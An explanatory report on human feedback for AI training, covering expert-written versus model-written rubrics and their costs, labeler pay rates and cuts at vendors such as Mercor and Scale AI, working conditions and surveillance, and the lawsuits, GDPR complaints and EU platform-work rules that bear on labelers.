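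Ceiling compression alone should also have lowered the model's agreement with the clinicians, but that agreement held steady or rose. Shah and colleagues attribute this to improvement in the model-written rubrics. But o3 wrote only one rubric per case, and that rubric was used to score all seven versions, so the notes changed, not the rubrics. Agreement may instead have held up because every rubric, whoever wrote it, had to include one criterion for completeness and one for not repeating what was already in the chart. A typical clinician's rubric had only five criteria, and these two may have decided more of the ranking once the notes had few other faults. On the earlier versions, where quality varied more, the model's rubrics were clearly a poorer substitute for a second clinician's.

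The model-written rubrics also skipped the test that nearly half of the clinicians' rubrics failed, which was whether a rubric scored a clinician's best note above the worst. Nobody knows how many of them would have passed. The comparison therefore favored the clinicians' rubrics, which had already been filtered, and this makes the model-written rubrics' later results more impressive. Running the test in this study would have required only some machine scoring, because clinicians had already marked the notes, but a new project would have to pay for that marking. Even two minutes of a clinician's time at $100 an hour costs more than 150 times as much as the 2-cent rubric.

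### Can models write the rubrics?

Developers have a strong financial reason to try. For HealthBench, a medical test described in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Rubrics for that many conversations would cost about $147,500 at $29.50 per conversation, but only $100 at 2 cents.

Results outside the clinic are less encouraging for rubrics that a model writes unaided. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, collected 1,147 pairs of answers, including many in which the worse answer looked better because it was longer, better formatted or more confident. Model judges that wrote their own rubrics chose the right answer about 58% of the time at best. Human-written rubrics raised accuracy by 27 points, and giving the models more computation did not close the gap. The models were good at checking explicit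 instructions but often missed unstated needs, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. *RubricRAG* (2026) also found that models were weak at writing rubrics without help. Showing them rubrics for similar questions reduced the number of missing and invented criteria, but their rubrics were still worse than human-written ones.

Newer methods test and revise the model's draft. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, a method from the vendor Handshake AI, have a model write five rubrics for a request. An AI judge then applies the criteria to sample answers from a stronger and a weaker model. For each criterion, the method calculates

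edge = stronger model's pass rate − weaker model's pass rate

The method keeps the rubric with the highest average edge, adds criteria for faults the rubric missed, and deletes any criterion with an edge below −0.10. The resulting scores matched those from expert rubrics 9% better than scores from the best competing method.

Deleting criteria in this way assumes that the stronger model's answers are better in every respect. If stronger models are more likely to cite a real but inapplicable statute, a criterion that penalizes this will have a negative edge, and the method may delete it. Experts are best placed to notice the mistake, but the method is meant to reduce the time they spend.

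*FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) spreads experts' work over many questions. Finance experts write general guidance once and screen a bank of criteria drafted by models. For each new question, one model researches the correct figures and writes a rubric, a model from another company checks every source and calculation, and a person steps in if the process fails. This makes the criteria more specific. On one financial test, a rubric from a single request to a model covered 65% of the experts' criteria by topic, but only 33% when the expected value also had to match. *FinAutoRubric* reached 61% on that stricter measure. Without the expected value, a judge can check that an answer states a company's debt ratio, but not whether the ratio is right.

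Three experienced in-house analysts then compared expert rubrics with generated ones for 45 questions, without knowing which was which. They preferred the generated rubric in 107 of 135 verdicts and the expert one in 21, with seven ties. The two rubrics had different point formats, which made them distinguishable but didn't reveal their sources. The result would have been more convincing with analysts from outside the project. The analysts also objected to some of the generated rubrics. One gave half its points for a new chief executive's name and start date, although most of the question was about the share price. Others gave points for figures that the question had not asked for, or accepted answers too far from the correct value.

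These rubrics cost more than a single request to a model. The model that writes them can work for up to an hour on each question, and the models that review them for up to 50 minutes in total. But these rubrics avoid a recurring expense of handwritten ones, which experts have to redo when a new filing changes the right answer.

### Errors that someone can find

A rubric records what an expert was looking for, so someone else can check it, while a comparison records only which answer the expert preferred and perhaps a comment. Lee and colleagues found errors in three of the 45 expert rubrics. One stated that two of Intel's business lines had shrunk in 2024, but the researchers confirmed in the company's annual filing that both had grown. A developer that had bought only comparisons from the same expert would have had no such statement to check.

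Auditing adds to the price of a rubric. For *APEX-Agents*, experts who had not written or reviewed the tasks worked through 96 of them from scratch, averaging 1.37 hours per task. They found a minor problem with the request, rubric or labeling in 10% of the tasks. At $125 an hour, that check would cost about $171 per task.

Checking a rubric for mistakes is worth more when a developer reuses the rubric heavily. When a developer pools comparisons from different lawyers, the lawyers' mistakes partly cancel out, but an AI judge repeats a rubric's mistake every time it applies the faulty criterion. In *APEX-Agents*, one wrong criterion would have affected the scores of 64 outputs.

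## What are labelers paid, and why do the rates differ so much?

A rubric that takes a lawyer two hours to write costs $250 at $125 an hour, but $800 at $400 an hour, the rate advertised for some attorneys. It costs $48 at $24 an hour, one platform's median rate in December 2026 for law, medicine and finance work open to US residents.

### Advertised rates in December 2026

The $24 comes from *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board AITraining.jobs compiles from the public listings of recruiting platforms such as Mercor and Surge AI. The board calculates each platform's median advertised hourly rate for each kind of work. The table gives the lowest and highest of those medians as of December 4, 2026.

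| Work | Lowest platform median | Highest platform median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, medicine and finance, open to US residents | $24 (Volga Partners) | $300 (Surge AI) | 12.5 |
| Trying to make models misbehave, open to US residents | $50 (Mercor) | $150 (AfterQuery) | 3.0 |
| Law | $20 (RWS) | $141 (IXO) | 7.1 |
| Medicine and nursing | $37 (Invisible) | $180 (Handshake AI) | 4.9 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 (Volga Partners) | $180 (Surge AI) | 10.0 |
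| Software and IT | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | $110 (IXO) | 3.7 |
| Any work in English | $12 (OpenTrain AI) | $160 (Alignerr) | 13.3 |

The last five rows appear to include jobs outside the US, which probably brings down some of the low figures. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (AITraining.jobs, 2026) gives a median of $50 an hour and a typical range of $35 to $150, based on 3,262 advertised rates across all types of work and all countries. *AI Training Coding Jobs* (AITraining.jobs, 2026) gives a median of $60 for coding.

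Bloomberg's October figures, which PYMNTS relayed, are the tops of hourly pay ranges: $400 for civil rights attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and $120 for software engineers. OpenTrain AI's August listing, *Civil Rights Attorney, BigLaw* (2026), offers $140 to $400 an hour and requires an active US law license. An attorney hired at the bottom of that range would earn $140 for a comparison that takes an hour, about a third of the top rate.

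The median advertised rate can differ a lot from what a typical labeler earns. Suppose nine listings each hire 20 people at $100 an hour and a tenth hires 5,000 people at $21. The median listing would pay $100, but the median worker would earn $21. Large projects like this exist, and they may never appear on a public job board, because vendors often fill them by emailing people already registered with them. About a fifth of the open roles on AITraining.jobs state no hourly rate. The board also earns commissions on some sign-ups, so it has a reason to make the work look attractive, although the rates come from the platforms' listings.

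Listings also leave out how many hours the job will last and whether anyone got it.

### What an average day's pay hides

The New York Times reported in August 2026 that Mercor, one of the largest vendors, had 30,000 contractors and paid them over $4 million a day, an average of about $133 each.

Mercor's average rate in October was $110 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026). At that rate, the daily average of $133 per person pays for an hour and 13 minutes of work, but it could equally pay for a little over six hours at $21. The daily average doesn't show whether the work was done by a radiologist who put in an hour after a hospital shift or someone who tagged videos all day. It also doesn't show how many of the 30,000 worked on a given day. If a third of them did, they averaged $400 each and the rest earned nothing.

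The hourly average also hides large differences in pay. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, put it at $95 in September 2025, according to Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. Around that time, more than 5,000 Mercor contractors were working on a single project at $21 an hour. If they made up a sixth of the workforce, the remaining 25,000 would have had to average about $110 for the overall figure to reach $95. Foody also said that rivals such as Scale and Surge paid about $30. That is hard to reconcile with Surge's place at the top of the December 2026 rate card, though the rate card covers a later date and Surge's advertised expert jobs may be a small part of its work.

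In October 2025, Mercor paid over $1.5 million a day to a similar number of people, or about $50 a day each. Daily pay per contractor therefore rose by a factor of about 2.7 in less than a year, while the average hourly rate rose by only 16%. If the averages are comparable, most of the increase must have come from more paid hours.

### Effective hourly pay

Labelers also put in hours that nobody pays for: tests to qualify for a project, training, and waiting for tasks. Effective hourly pay is earnings divided by all the hours given to the work. With an advertised rate w, p paid hours and u unpaid hours,

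effective hourly pay = w·p / (p + u)

A labeler who works 20 hours at $50 an hour and spends another eight on unpaid tests and training earns $1,000 for 28 hours, or about $36 an hour.

Unpaid training lowers a labeler's average hourly pay most when the project is short. The newsletter Breaking Even This Week, summarizing an investigation from December 2025, says workers on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for expert labelers, reported 40 hours of unpaid onboarding. At $50 an hour, a labeler who then worked 160 paid hours would average $40 an hour with the onboarding included. The average would fall to $25 with 40 paid hours, and to about $14 with two eight-hour days. Projects can end that quickly. One worker, whom Dzieza calls Katya, had been on her first project for two days when Mercor paused it, and Mercor canceled it a few days later.

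Waiting time is harder to count. On Katya's second project, managers would announce that tasks were coming in half an hour, and everyone dropped what they were doing to claim some before the tasks ran out. Time spent near a laptop waiting for such a message isn't quite work or leisure. If the labeler in the $36 example was also on call for 12 hours, counting those hours would lower effective pay to $25. Comparisons between surveys depend heavily on whether they count waiting time. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* project surveyed US data workers and covered both waiting and unpaid training.

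Workers also earn little at a decent hourly rate if they can't get enough hours. The newsletter describes an Outlier project that paid 99 cents for three minutes of work, or nearly $20 an hour, but allowed only three minutes every two days.

### By the hour or by the task

When buyers pay by the task instead of by the hour, labelers bear the risk that an item will take longer than expected. The Korean legal experts who worked on *KoBLEX* were paid by the task, so they earned about $30 an hour only if the researchers had estimated the time correctly. The risk is greater for long material, since two contracts of the same length can take very different amounts of time to check.

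Hourly contracts can work similarly when the vendor sets a target time for each task. In Dzieza's feature, one retail expert's target fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. If a task still took eight hours and she could bill only the target, she would earn 44% of her hourly rate. Chris, a television producer, turned off the timing software while he read instructions. When he went over the target, he kept working unpaid because he had seen people who admitted to going over disappear from the project the next day.

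Mercor's records would show Chris as a fast worker earning his full hourly rate. A developer that used those records to estimate how long a judgment takes would underestimate it.

### Low-wage countries

Labelers in poorer countries often earn by the task, sometimes only a few cents for each one. In *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), AFP interviewed Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Medellín, Colombia, who works for five platforms and earns 5 to 25 cents a task. To make $16 an hour, she would have to finish a task every 56 seconds at 25 cents each, or every 11 seconds at 5 cents.

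AFP also reports that Remotasks, another Scale subsidiary, paid around one cent for tasks that could take several hours. Scale told AFP that its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage in every country where it operates. Both claims can't be true of the same work, but the one-cent figure may describe the worst tasks rather than typical ones. There is no way to check either claim without a record of how long each task took and what it paid. Scale also acknowledged to AFP that Remotasks had reduced its presence in Kenya, and said that workers there had been paid for all completed tasks.

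Some of the best-known pay figures for low-wage countries date from 2023 or earlier, before most of the market for expert work existed. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that Kenyans who labeled violent and sexual text for OpenAI through the outsourcing company Sama took home less than $2 an hour, under a contract that had already ended. Later that year, the Washington Post found that Remotasks workers in the Philippines often earned less than the local minimum wage of $6 to $10 a day. In India, the nonprofit Karya was paying about $5 an hour in 2023, which Time put at nearly 20 times the legal minimum. Karya's rate shows that even then, pay in a poor country depended a good deal on who was buying the work.

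Professional knowledge raises pay in most places, but pay also depends on the country. The Chinese legal experts who reviewed consultations for Zhang and colleagues earned $15 an hour, about a ninth of the lowest rate in the civil rights attorney listing. Part of that gap may reflect the difference between academic and commercial budgets. According to AFP, Outlier listed jobs in 2025 at $30 to $50 an hour for experts in biology, Malay and coding in Spanish, so a fluent Malay speaker could earn about as much as a biologist.

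### Rate cuts

The best-documented pay cut came in November 2025, when Mercor ended Musen, the Meta project that paid $21 an hour. Workers had recently heard that it would run until the end of the year. Mercor then offered them $16 an hour on a project called Nova. One contractor who moved to Nova told Business Insider that the tasks were the same.

In its email to the contractors, Mercor promised steadier work and higher weekly hour limits. Someone who had earned $420 for 20 hours on Musen needed a little over 26 hours on Nova to earn the same. The cut also took the rate below the minimum wage in California and some other states. Mercor said it would not actively hire in those states, but it let people already on the project continue. A spokesperson called Business Insider's information "inaccurate" without saying which details were wrong.

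Workers have also reported larger cuts. Another Mercor worker told Business Insider that a project had closed and a similar one had opened at $10 an hour less. Katya's third project paid $8 less than her first, and she had to finish a harder version of the task in the same time. Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed described pay falling or demands rising as projects went on. The newsletter reported that effective pay on Outlier fell from about $50 an hour to about $20. These are all workers' accounts, and people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a journalist, so they show that cuts happen but not how common they are.

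People across the industry told Dzieza that pay cuts can happen without anyone planning them. A developer buys a batch of data, tests its effect on the model and asks for something slightly different. The new instructions make each task take longer, so the price the vendor quoted is now too low, and the vendor either lowers pay or shortens the target time.

Thousands of people joined Nova anyway. The contractor who moved across said they had wanted to boycott Nova but could not afford to. Others complained on Mercor's Reddit forum and, when moderators deleted their posts, on two unofficial ones. Some Outlier workers left, according to Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*. Kenyan labelers have an 800-member association, which in October 2025 was about to publish a code of conduct for the platforms. In the US, the main organized response has been lawsuits over whether labelers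 are really independent contractors. Katya decided $16 wasn't worth it and applied for a job in a coffee shop, but then one of her paused projects resumed.

### Why the rates differ

Rates differ partly because some platforms recruit in countries where wages are lower. The rate card offers a rough test of this. In law, medicine and finance, the highest platform median is 25 times the lowest when jobs in all countries are counted, and 12.5 times the lowest when only jobs open to US residents are counted.

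Across the other kinds of work, though, the US filter makes little difference. The typical ratio between the best- and worst-paying platforms is 3.8 for all countries and 4.35 for jobs open to US residents. The filter also includes the 18% of roles that AITraining.jobs counts as open worldwide, even if the platform set its rate for workers in Nairobi.

Some of the remaining gap comes from comparing different kinds of work. The category "law, medicine and finance" can include both a surgeon and a bookkeeper. Pay also varies widely within narrower fields, by a factor of seven in law, for example, but one legal job may require a license and ten years at a large firm while another is open to any law graduate.

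Labeling rates generally rise with what a profession earns elsewhere, as economists would expect, since people can turn down work that pays less than their next best option. But platforms don't have to match a lawyer's ordinary billing rate. In the study that compared rubrics with comparisons, Snorkel's lawyers typically received $100 to $150 an hour, while the researchers valued time at large law firms at $1,000 an hour. A billing rate also covers offices and staff, and professionals with full-time jobs who label in the evening often give up free time rather than paid work.

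Two people with the same training can have very different alternatives to labeling work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees and full-time employees earning extra money after hours. An employed radiologist can turn down a poor rate, but a copywriter whose clients have moved to chatbots often can't, because her best alternative may be a job at a coffee shop.

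Scarcity is harder to separate from outside earnings, because radiologists have both a rare skill and a high salary. Dzieza describes a linguist who had steady rubric work for a year, until models improved so much that he could rarely find a question they failed, and the project ended. His degree was as rare as before, and nothing suggests that his prospects elsewhere had changed, but the developer no longer needed his knowledge. By then the vendors were looking for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers instead. Labelers earn a high rate for a skill only while it is uncommon and models still get it wrong, which may be why the advertised rates for a field can change within months.

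Country and skill can't explain the cut from $21 to $16, since the same people did the same work. Two other explanations fit, one of which is a surplus of labor. The job-search company Handshake found in August 2025 that job postings on its site had fallen by more than 16% in a year, while each listing received 26% more applications. Katya applied for dozens of labeling projects and got three. Her history and those of other workers Dzieza interviewed suggest that people displaced by AI are part of the surplus, although the Handshake figures do not show why hiring fell.

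The other is a shortage of buyers. Only about half a dozen AI companies buy this data in bulk, so a labeler who leaves one vendor often ends up working for the same developers through another. Confidentiality agreements make this worse, because labelers cannot tell a new employer exactly what work they have done. Matthew McMullen, an industry executive, told Dzieza that "this silence is like their pricing power." The economist Daron Acemoglu argued in the same feature that whole professions could end up underbidding each other unless people who produce data can bargain together.

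Both explanations predict the pay cut on Nova, so the cut doesn't show which matters more. If the surplus is the main cause, pay should recover when laid-off professionals find other jobs, but it could stay low even then if the main cause is the small number of buyers.

Neither has held down pay for everyone. Mercor's reported average rose from $95 to $110 an hour over roughly the year that included the Nova cut. A shortage of licensed specialists alongside a surplus of general writers and taggers could explain why the average rose despite the cut. So could a shift away from low-paid projects, which would raise the average even if no individual labeler got a raise. Such a shift was under way elsewhere in the industry. In late 2025 Scale cut a team of generalist contractors, and xAI dismissed more than 500 labelers to concentrate on specialists.

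## What are the working conditions, and what protection does the law give?

Expert contractors claim tasks on platforms such as Scale AI's Outlier and can in principle stop whenever they like. Outsourced raters work for companies such as Telus and GlobalLogic, often as part-time employees, and grade search results and chatbot answers under time limits. The two groups share many complaints, but the law treats them differently.

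### An expert contractor's week

A new project often starts with a qualification test, which many platforms don't pay for, and passing doesn't guarantee work. One worker who had used several platforms, including Outlier, told researchers for the Communications Workers of America that people could qualify and never get a task. On another platform, Mindrift, managers announced a project called "Elephant" and told people who wanted it to post elephant emojis. A worker named Tasneem told the Pulitzer Center that anyone who wasn't fast enough missed out.

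A timer starts when a labeler opens a task. A former Outlier worker described projects where a task expired after an hour and paid nothing to anyone who hadn't finished. On another project, labelers had two hours to make a model misbehave and earned nothing if they failed. A labeler who succeeded three times out of four, and spent nearly two hours on each attempt, would earn about 75% of the advertised rate. Working harder may not help much, because the time also depends on how the model responds.

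On some Outlier projects, software captures the labeler's screen about once a minute, or around 1,200 images in a 20-hour week. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) summarizes the company's notice about this software. The images can include other browser tabs, notifications and personal material. Scale says it deletes ordinary images after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation. Automated detections can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single image. Labelers can refuse monitoring, but then they can't do paid work on projects that require it.

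Workers who are marked down or lose access to their accounts can find it hard to learn why. A business specialist on Outlier told the union's researchers that a reviewer with no background in business had marked their work down. Managers suggested doing more tasks to raise the average instead of appealing. Another Outlier worker lost access for three months over an alleged breach of the rules, received what looked like a template reply from support, and got back in only because a manager intervened. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a labeler in India describes earning $20 to $30 over about three days, then losing the account and receiving nothing. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions.

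Experts have secrecy agreements with vendors and may also owe secrecy to other employers. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ says OpenAI reportedly asked contractors, through the vendor Handshake AI, to upload real documents, spreadsheets and code from past and current jobs. A lawyer or engineer who did so could breach a duty to a client or employer, and a contract with the vendor would not remove that duty.

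### Five minutes per task

A rater at Digitive, one of GlobalLogic's subcontractors, described checking facts all day with five minutes for each task. A Telus worker had five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video ran for three hours. A worker who took ten minutes would be paid for five.

Raters doing the same work can have different employers and different benefits. GlobalLogic hires some directly and others through at least seven staffing firms. Those firms often give temporary staff no paid holidays or vacation, and contractors no paid time off.

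Some of the material is disturbing. One Telus worker had watched videos of people dying and of cats being tortured, and feared that opting out would mean getting no tasks. A GlobalLogic contractor described queues of material about suicide, mutilation and child sexual abuse, which raters at one time could not refuse. Managers later introduced a consent form, but told raters that signing it was mandatory.

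Outsourcing firms elsewhere recruit people who are even less able to refuse. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Data Workers' Inquiry* describes companies in Kenya that looked for workers in slums, and migrants in Germany whose residence permits depended on their contracts. According to *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), African workers who campaigned after losing their jobs objected to the conditions, not to the work itself, and wanted recognition of their skills.

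### Why people stay

Many labelers in the US want to keep these jobs if the pay and conditions improve. They like working from home, choosing their hours and taking breaks when they need them. One rater caught Covid three times while working on a campus, with worse lasting symptoms each time, and moved to online work to avoid catching it again. Another looked after her daughter between tasks because she couldn't afford childcare.

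Some workers also enjoy the job. One GlobalLogic rater had become good at judging whether chatbot answers were accurate and well written, and liked doing it until managers changed her tasks without warning. Other workers made friends with colleagues they had only met online.

A larger European survey found similar reasons for doing this work. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* reports that the researcher Ter Hoeven and her team posted a short questionnaire as a task on several platforms, and more than 5,000 people completed it. Many were highly educated but had trouble getting ordinary jobs, often because they were migrants or cared for relatives. Someone who can't commute or work fixed hours may find a flexible job worth keeping even on poor terms, which makes it easier for a vendor to worsen those terms.

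### A survey of 160 US data workers

The most detailed recent survey of US workers comes from the advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union, which is part of the Communications Workers of America. Between April and July 2025 they surveyed 160 data workers, including labelers, content moderators and technical writers, and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. Respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

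The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over a full year. The median hourly wage was $21 for full-time employees, $20.50 for contractors and $14.60 for part-time employees. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, 22% had at some point been homeless because they couldn't afford housing, and only 23% had health insurance through their employer.

| Condition | Share of respondents |
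|---|---|
| Must be on call when there are no tasks | 85% |
| Wait at least three hours a week for tasks | 66% |
| Wait more than eight hours a week for tasks | 26% |
| Receive pay for time without tasks | 30% |
| Receive no pay for qualification tests | 53% |
| Receive no pay for training | 26% |
| Have been suspended | 31% |
| Find the standards for keeping the job completely clear | 14% |
| Have an employer that offers no mental health support | 62% |

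Someone who earned $15 for each of 29 hours and waited another eight without pay would average less than $12 an hour. Only 22 respondents had ever calculated their pay with waiting time included, and 73% of them believed they had earned less than the minimum wage for some period. A study quoted by AlgorithmWatch found 7.8 unpaid hours for every 14.8 paid ones, so about a third of the time spent on the platform was unpaid.

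Target times applied to 69% of respondents, and more than half of those said the targets were often too short to do the task accurately. Over 60% skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because of this, and a third did so frequently every week. At least several times a week, nearly half of respondents received tasks they had not been properly trained for, and only 13% said this never happened. Of the people who had been suspended, 88% were not paid during the suspension.

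The researchers tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through worker networks. People with complaints are more likely to answer a survey that reaches them this way, so the percentages probably overstate how common bad conditions are. But some people may have stayed away because of secrecy agreements or fear of losing work, which could make the percentages too low. Even a random sample of 160 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

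The survey is better evidence that these practices exist at several large vendors. Comparisons within the sample are also more reliable than the overall percentages, because both groups were recruited in a similar way. Training was unpaid for 56% of contractors but only 10% of full-time employees. That gap is too large to attribute to chance, even with only about 30 contractors in the sample.

We can learn little about the expert market from those 30 or so people. The contractors' median wage comes from 21 answers, and the researchers left out two much higher ones. Most respondents were employees of outsourcing firms, while a physician or lawyer on Mercor is typically a contractor with another source of income. The European survey did not recruit through a union, but people who had already left a platform or lost access to it could not have answered the survey there.

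### What employee status would cost

US law gives employees a minimum wage, overtime pay, insurance for injuries at work and protection against discrimination. Independent contractors mostly have to negotiate these things for themselves. A vendor that uses contractors can therefore not pay for tests, training or waiting time, so it has less reason to keep them short.

Suppose a contractor in California earns $21 an hour for 20 paid hours in a week and spends ten more on unpaid tests, training and waiting. If a court decided that the contractor was an employee and that the ten unpaid hours counted as work, the vendor would owe at least the state minimum wage for them. In 2026 that is $16.90 an hour, or $169. Including the employer's 7.65% payroll tax for Social Security and Medicare, the vendor would pay $634 for the week instead of $420, or 51% more.

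For an expert on $110 an hour with the same hours, the cost would rise from $2,200 to about $2,550, or 16%. The extra hours cost the same $169, which is a much smaller share of an expert's pay. Overtime, expenses and penalties for past violations would add to this. Employee status would therefore raise the cost of generalist work by a much larger percentage than the cost of expert work, at least where vendors can pay the minimum wage for training and waiting.

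Employee status doesn't guarantee good conditions, though. The part-time employees in the survey had the lowest median wage, and many of the complaints about impossible time limits came from raters at companies that mainly hire employees.

### The lawsuits

California makes it hard for a company to classify a worker as a contractor. Under the state's ABC test, a worker is an employee unless the company proves all three of these things: that it does not control how the work is done, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the worker independently runs a business doing that kind of work.

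Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, sued Scale AI in December 2024. The complaint alleged that Scale had advertised $25 to $40 an hour and then used software to reduce or deny payments, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). It also described regular screenshots and transfers to lower-paying projects without notice.

Scale disputed the claims but agreed to pay $12.5 million, and a San Francisco court gave the settlement preliminary approval. The settlement covers people who worked for Scale while living in California between December 10, 2020 and February 28, 2026, including those hired through the staffing firm HireArt. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million* argues that Scale was in a weak position under the ABC test because it closely supervised the workers and its main business was selling labeled data. The law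 firm represents employees and invites labelers to become clients, so it has an interest in making such cases look strong.

The settlement leaves open whether labelers are employees, since Scale denied liability and no court ruled on the question. It is also small for the industry. Mercor pays its contractors that much in about three days, at the rate reported in August 2026. If 10,000 people shared the fund, each would get $1,250 before legal fees.

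Outlier workers also sued Scale over assignments to write prompts about violence and abuse, saying the company had not protected them from psychological harm. Chloe Agape, a former employee in New York, sued Scale and HireArt in May 2025 over alleged wage theft. On the same day, the US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale, Gazetteer SF reported. Without a federal case, labelers depend more on state law and private lawyers, and few states have a test as strict as California's.

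Workers have also sued Surge AI and Mercor over their status as contractors. The Scale settlement doesn't bind either company, but the ABC test would raise similar problems for both in California. Surge sells labeled data, so labeling looks like part of its usual business. Mercor could argue that it is a recruiter and that labeling is its customers' business. It would still have to prove that it doesn't control the work, which would be hard on projects where it sets target times and tracks hours with software.

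### Who is watching the labeler?

*AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), by the Vienna privacy group noyb, announced five complaints filed against Scale AI on October 27 in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. Each complaint concerns an individual worker on Outlier, which according to noyb has more than 900,000 freelancers. The group argues that Outlier's tracking and repeated biometric identity checks violate the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It also says Scale failed to answer workers who asked for copies of their data.

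The tracking allegations go beyond screenshots. The French complaint alleges that a tool called Fullstory recorded cursor movements and keyboard input, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). The complaints also name trackers linked to LinkedIn, Facebook and TikTok. Scale told Reuters that the allegations were "unfounded and inaccurate", that it discloses its practices and that contributors consent to them. It said it uses these tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and pay people correctly.

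Identity checks address a real problem. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found a black market in European accounts, which attract buyers because platforms pay more in some countries than in others. A developer that pays for a German physician's judgment has good reason to check who is giving it, but the need to verify identity doesn't explain why a social network's advertising tracker would have to run while the physician works.

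Scale's claim about consent is also weaker than it sounds. As Popular AI points out, Scale says in its own notice that it relies on "legitimate interests" rather than consent under the GDPR for screen monitoring. This legal ground requires weighing the company's needs against the worker's rights. Consent would be hard to defend anyway, because the law requires people to give it freely and labelers who refuse monitoring lose access to the paid work that requires it.

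The unanswered requests matter for pay as well as privacy, because a labeler who wants to prove unpaid hours needs records, and the platform holds most of them. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* studied the industry using data that workers had obtained through such legal rights.

No regulator has ruled on the complaints. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, explains that the cases don't go to a single lead authority because Scale has no main office in the EU. Four national authorities will handle them and could reach different conclusions.

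### Europe's new rules for platform work

The EU's Platform Work Directive deals with employment status more directly. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Platform Work Directive including regulation of employment status* explains that when the facts indicate that a platform controls and directs someone's work, the law presumes the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive also has rules on software that manages people. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that workers can find out about automated systems, have a person review important decisions, and contest them. A labeler who lost an account because of an automated flag would have these rights.

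The directive covers work done entirely online, although public discussion of it is mostly about couriers and drivers. An unofficial summary, *Platform Work Directive*, includes freelance marketplaces such as Upwork among the platforms covered. Outlier is very likely covered too, since it distributes paid tasks through a website and uses software to monitor workers. A labeler on a covered platform might still count as self-employed, for example a radiologist who chooses when to work, turns down tasks freely and has many other clients.

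Most EU countries have yet to put these rules into national law. Only four met the December 2, 2026 deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reported that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by December 1. Lithuania appears to be the fourth, based on *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026).

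About half of the countries without a law were debating one at the start of December. The Czech Republic published a draft that would require platforms, including foreign ones, to register. Its main provisions would apply from January 1, 2027 (Szabová, 2026, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*). Germany had not published a draft by late September, when its upper house asked the government for a bill (Eurofound, 2026, *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive*).

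Workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has turned it into law. A labeler in Milan can now argue that Outlier must disprove an employment relationship, while one in Berlin still has to rely on existing German law. Vendors could also respond by recruiting elsewhere. Mercor said it would do this within the US for its $16-an-hour project.

The directive covers only work done in the EU, so it does not protect a Kenyan labeler whose judgments train a European model. A global standard could eventually help. In June 2025 the members of the International Labour Organization, the UN's labor agency, decided that its rules on platform work should take the form of a binding convention, and planned the final vote for June 2026. Such conventions bind only the countries that ratify them and normally take effect a year after the second ratification, so one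 adopted in June 2026 could not be in force by that December.

### What labelers have won by organizing

Organized workers have won some of the changes that labelers want. Google's search raters got their first raise in 2023, which took the lowest-paid from $10 an hour to $14. In 2024, workers at the outsourcing company Accenture who worked on Google's help pages negotiated a contract through the Alphabet Workers Union. It guarantees remote work, 30 days' notice of layoffs and six weeks of severance pay, and bans software that monitors keystrokes and mouse movements. Raters at GlobalLogic are campaigning for standard pay and paid time off, and say the company has retaliated against them.

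Expert contractors would find it harder to follow that route. US labor law protects employees who bargain together but excludes independent contractors, who risk breaking antitrust law if they agree on prices. This obstacle doesn't exist everywhere, but bargaining still requires a company willing to negotiate. Kenya's Data Labelers Association can publish a code of conduct for platforms, but a voluntary code won't oblige a vendor in San Francisco to change a time limit or restore an account.

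## Who sells human feedback, and how does the market set its price?

A developer can order finished judgments from a managed workforce, hire experts through a marketplace, recruit people from a research panel, or buy a simulated workplace for training a model. The largest vendors now sell more than one of these.

### The sellers in 2026

Scale AI and Surge AI run managed workforces but have small staffs of their own. Scale had about 1,300 full-time employees by the middle of 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*), and 凤凰网 reports that Scale claims to have more than 700,000 labelers with degrees. Surge had 110 employees in 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *Surge AI*, which lists the labeling platform Data Annotation as a Surge subsidiary.

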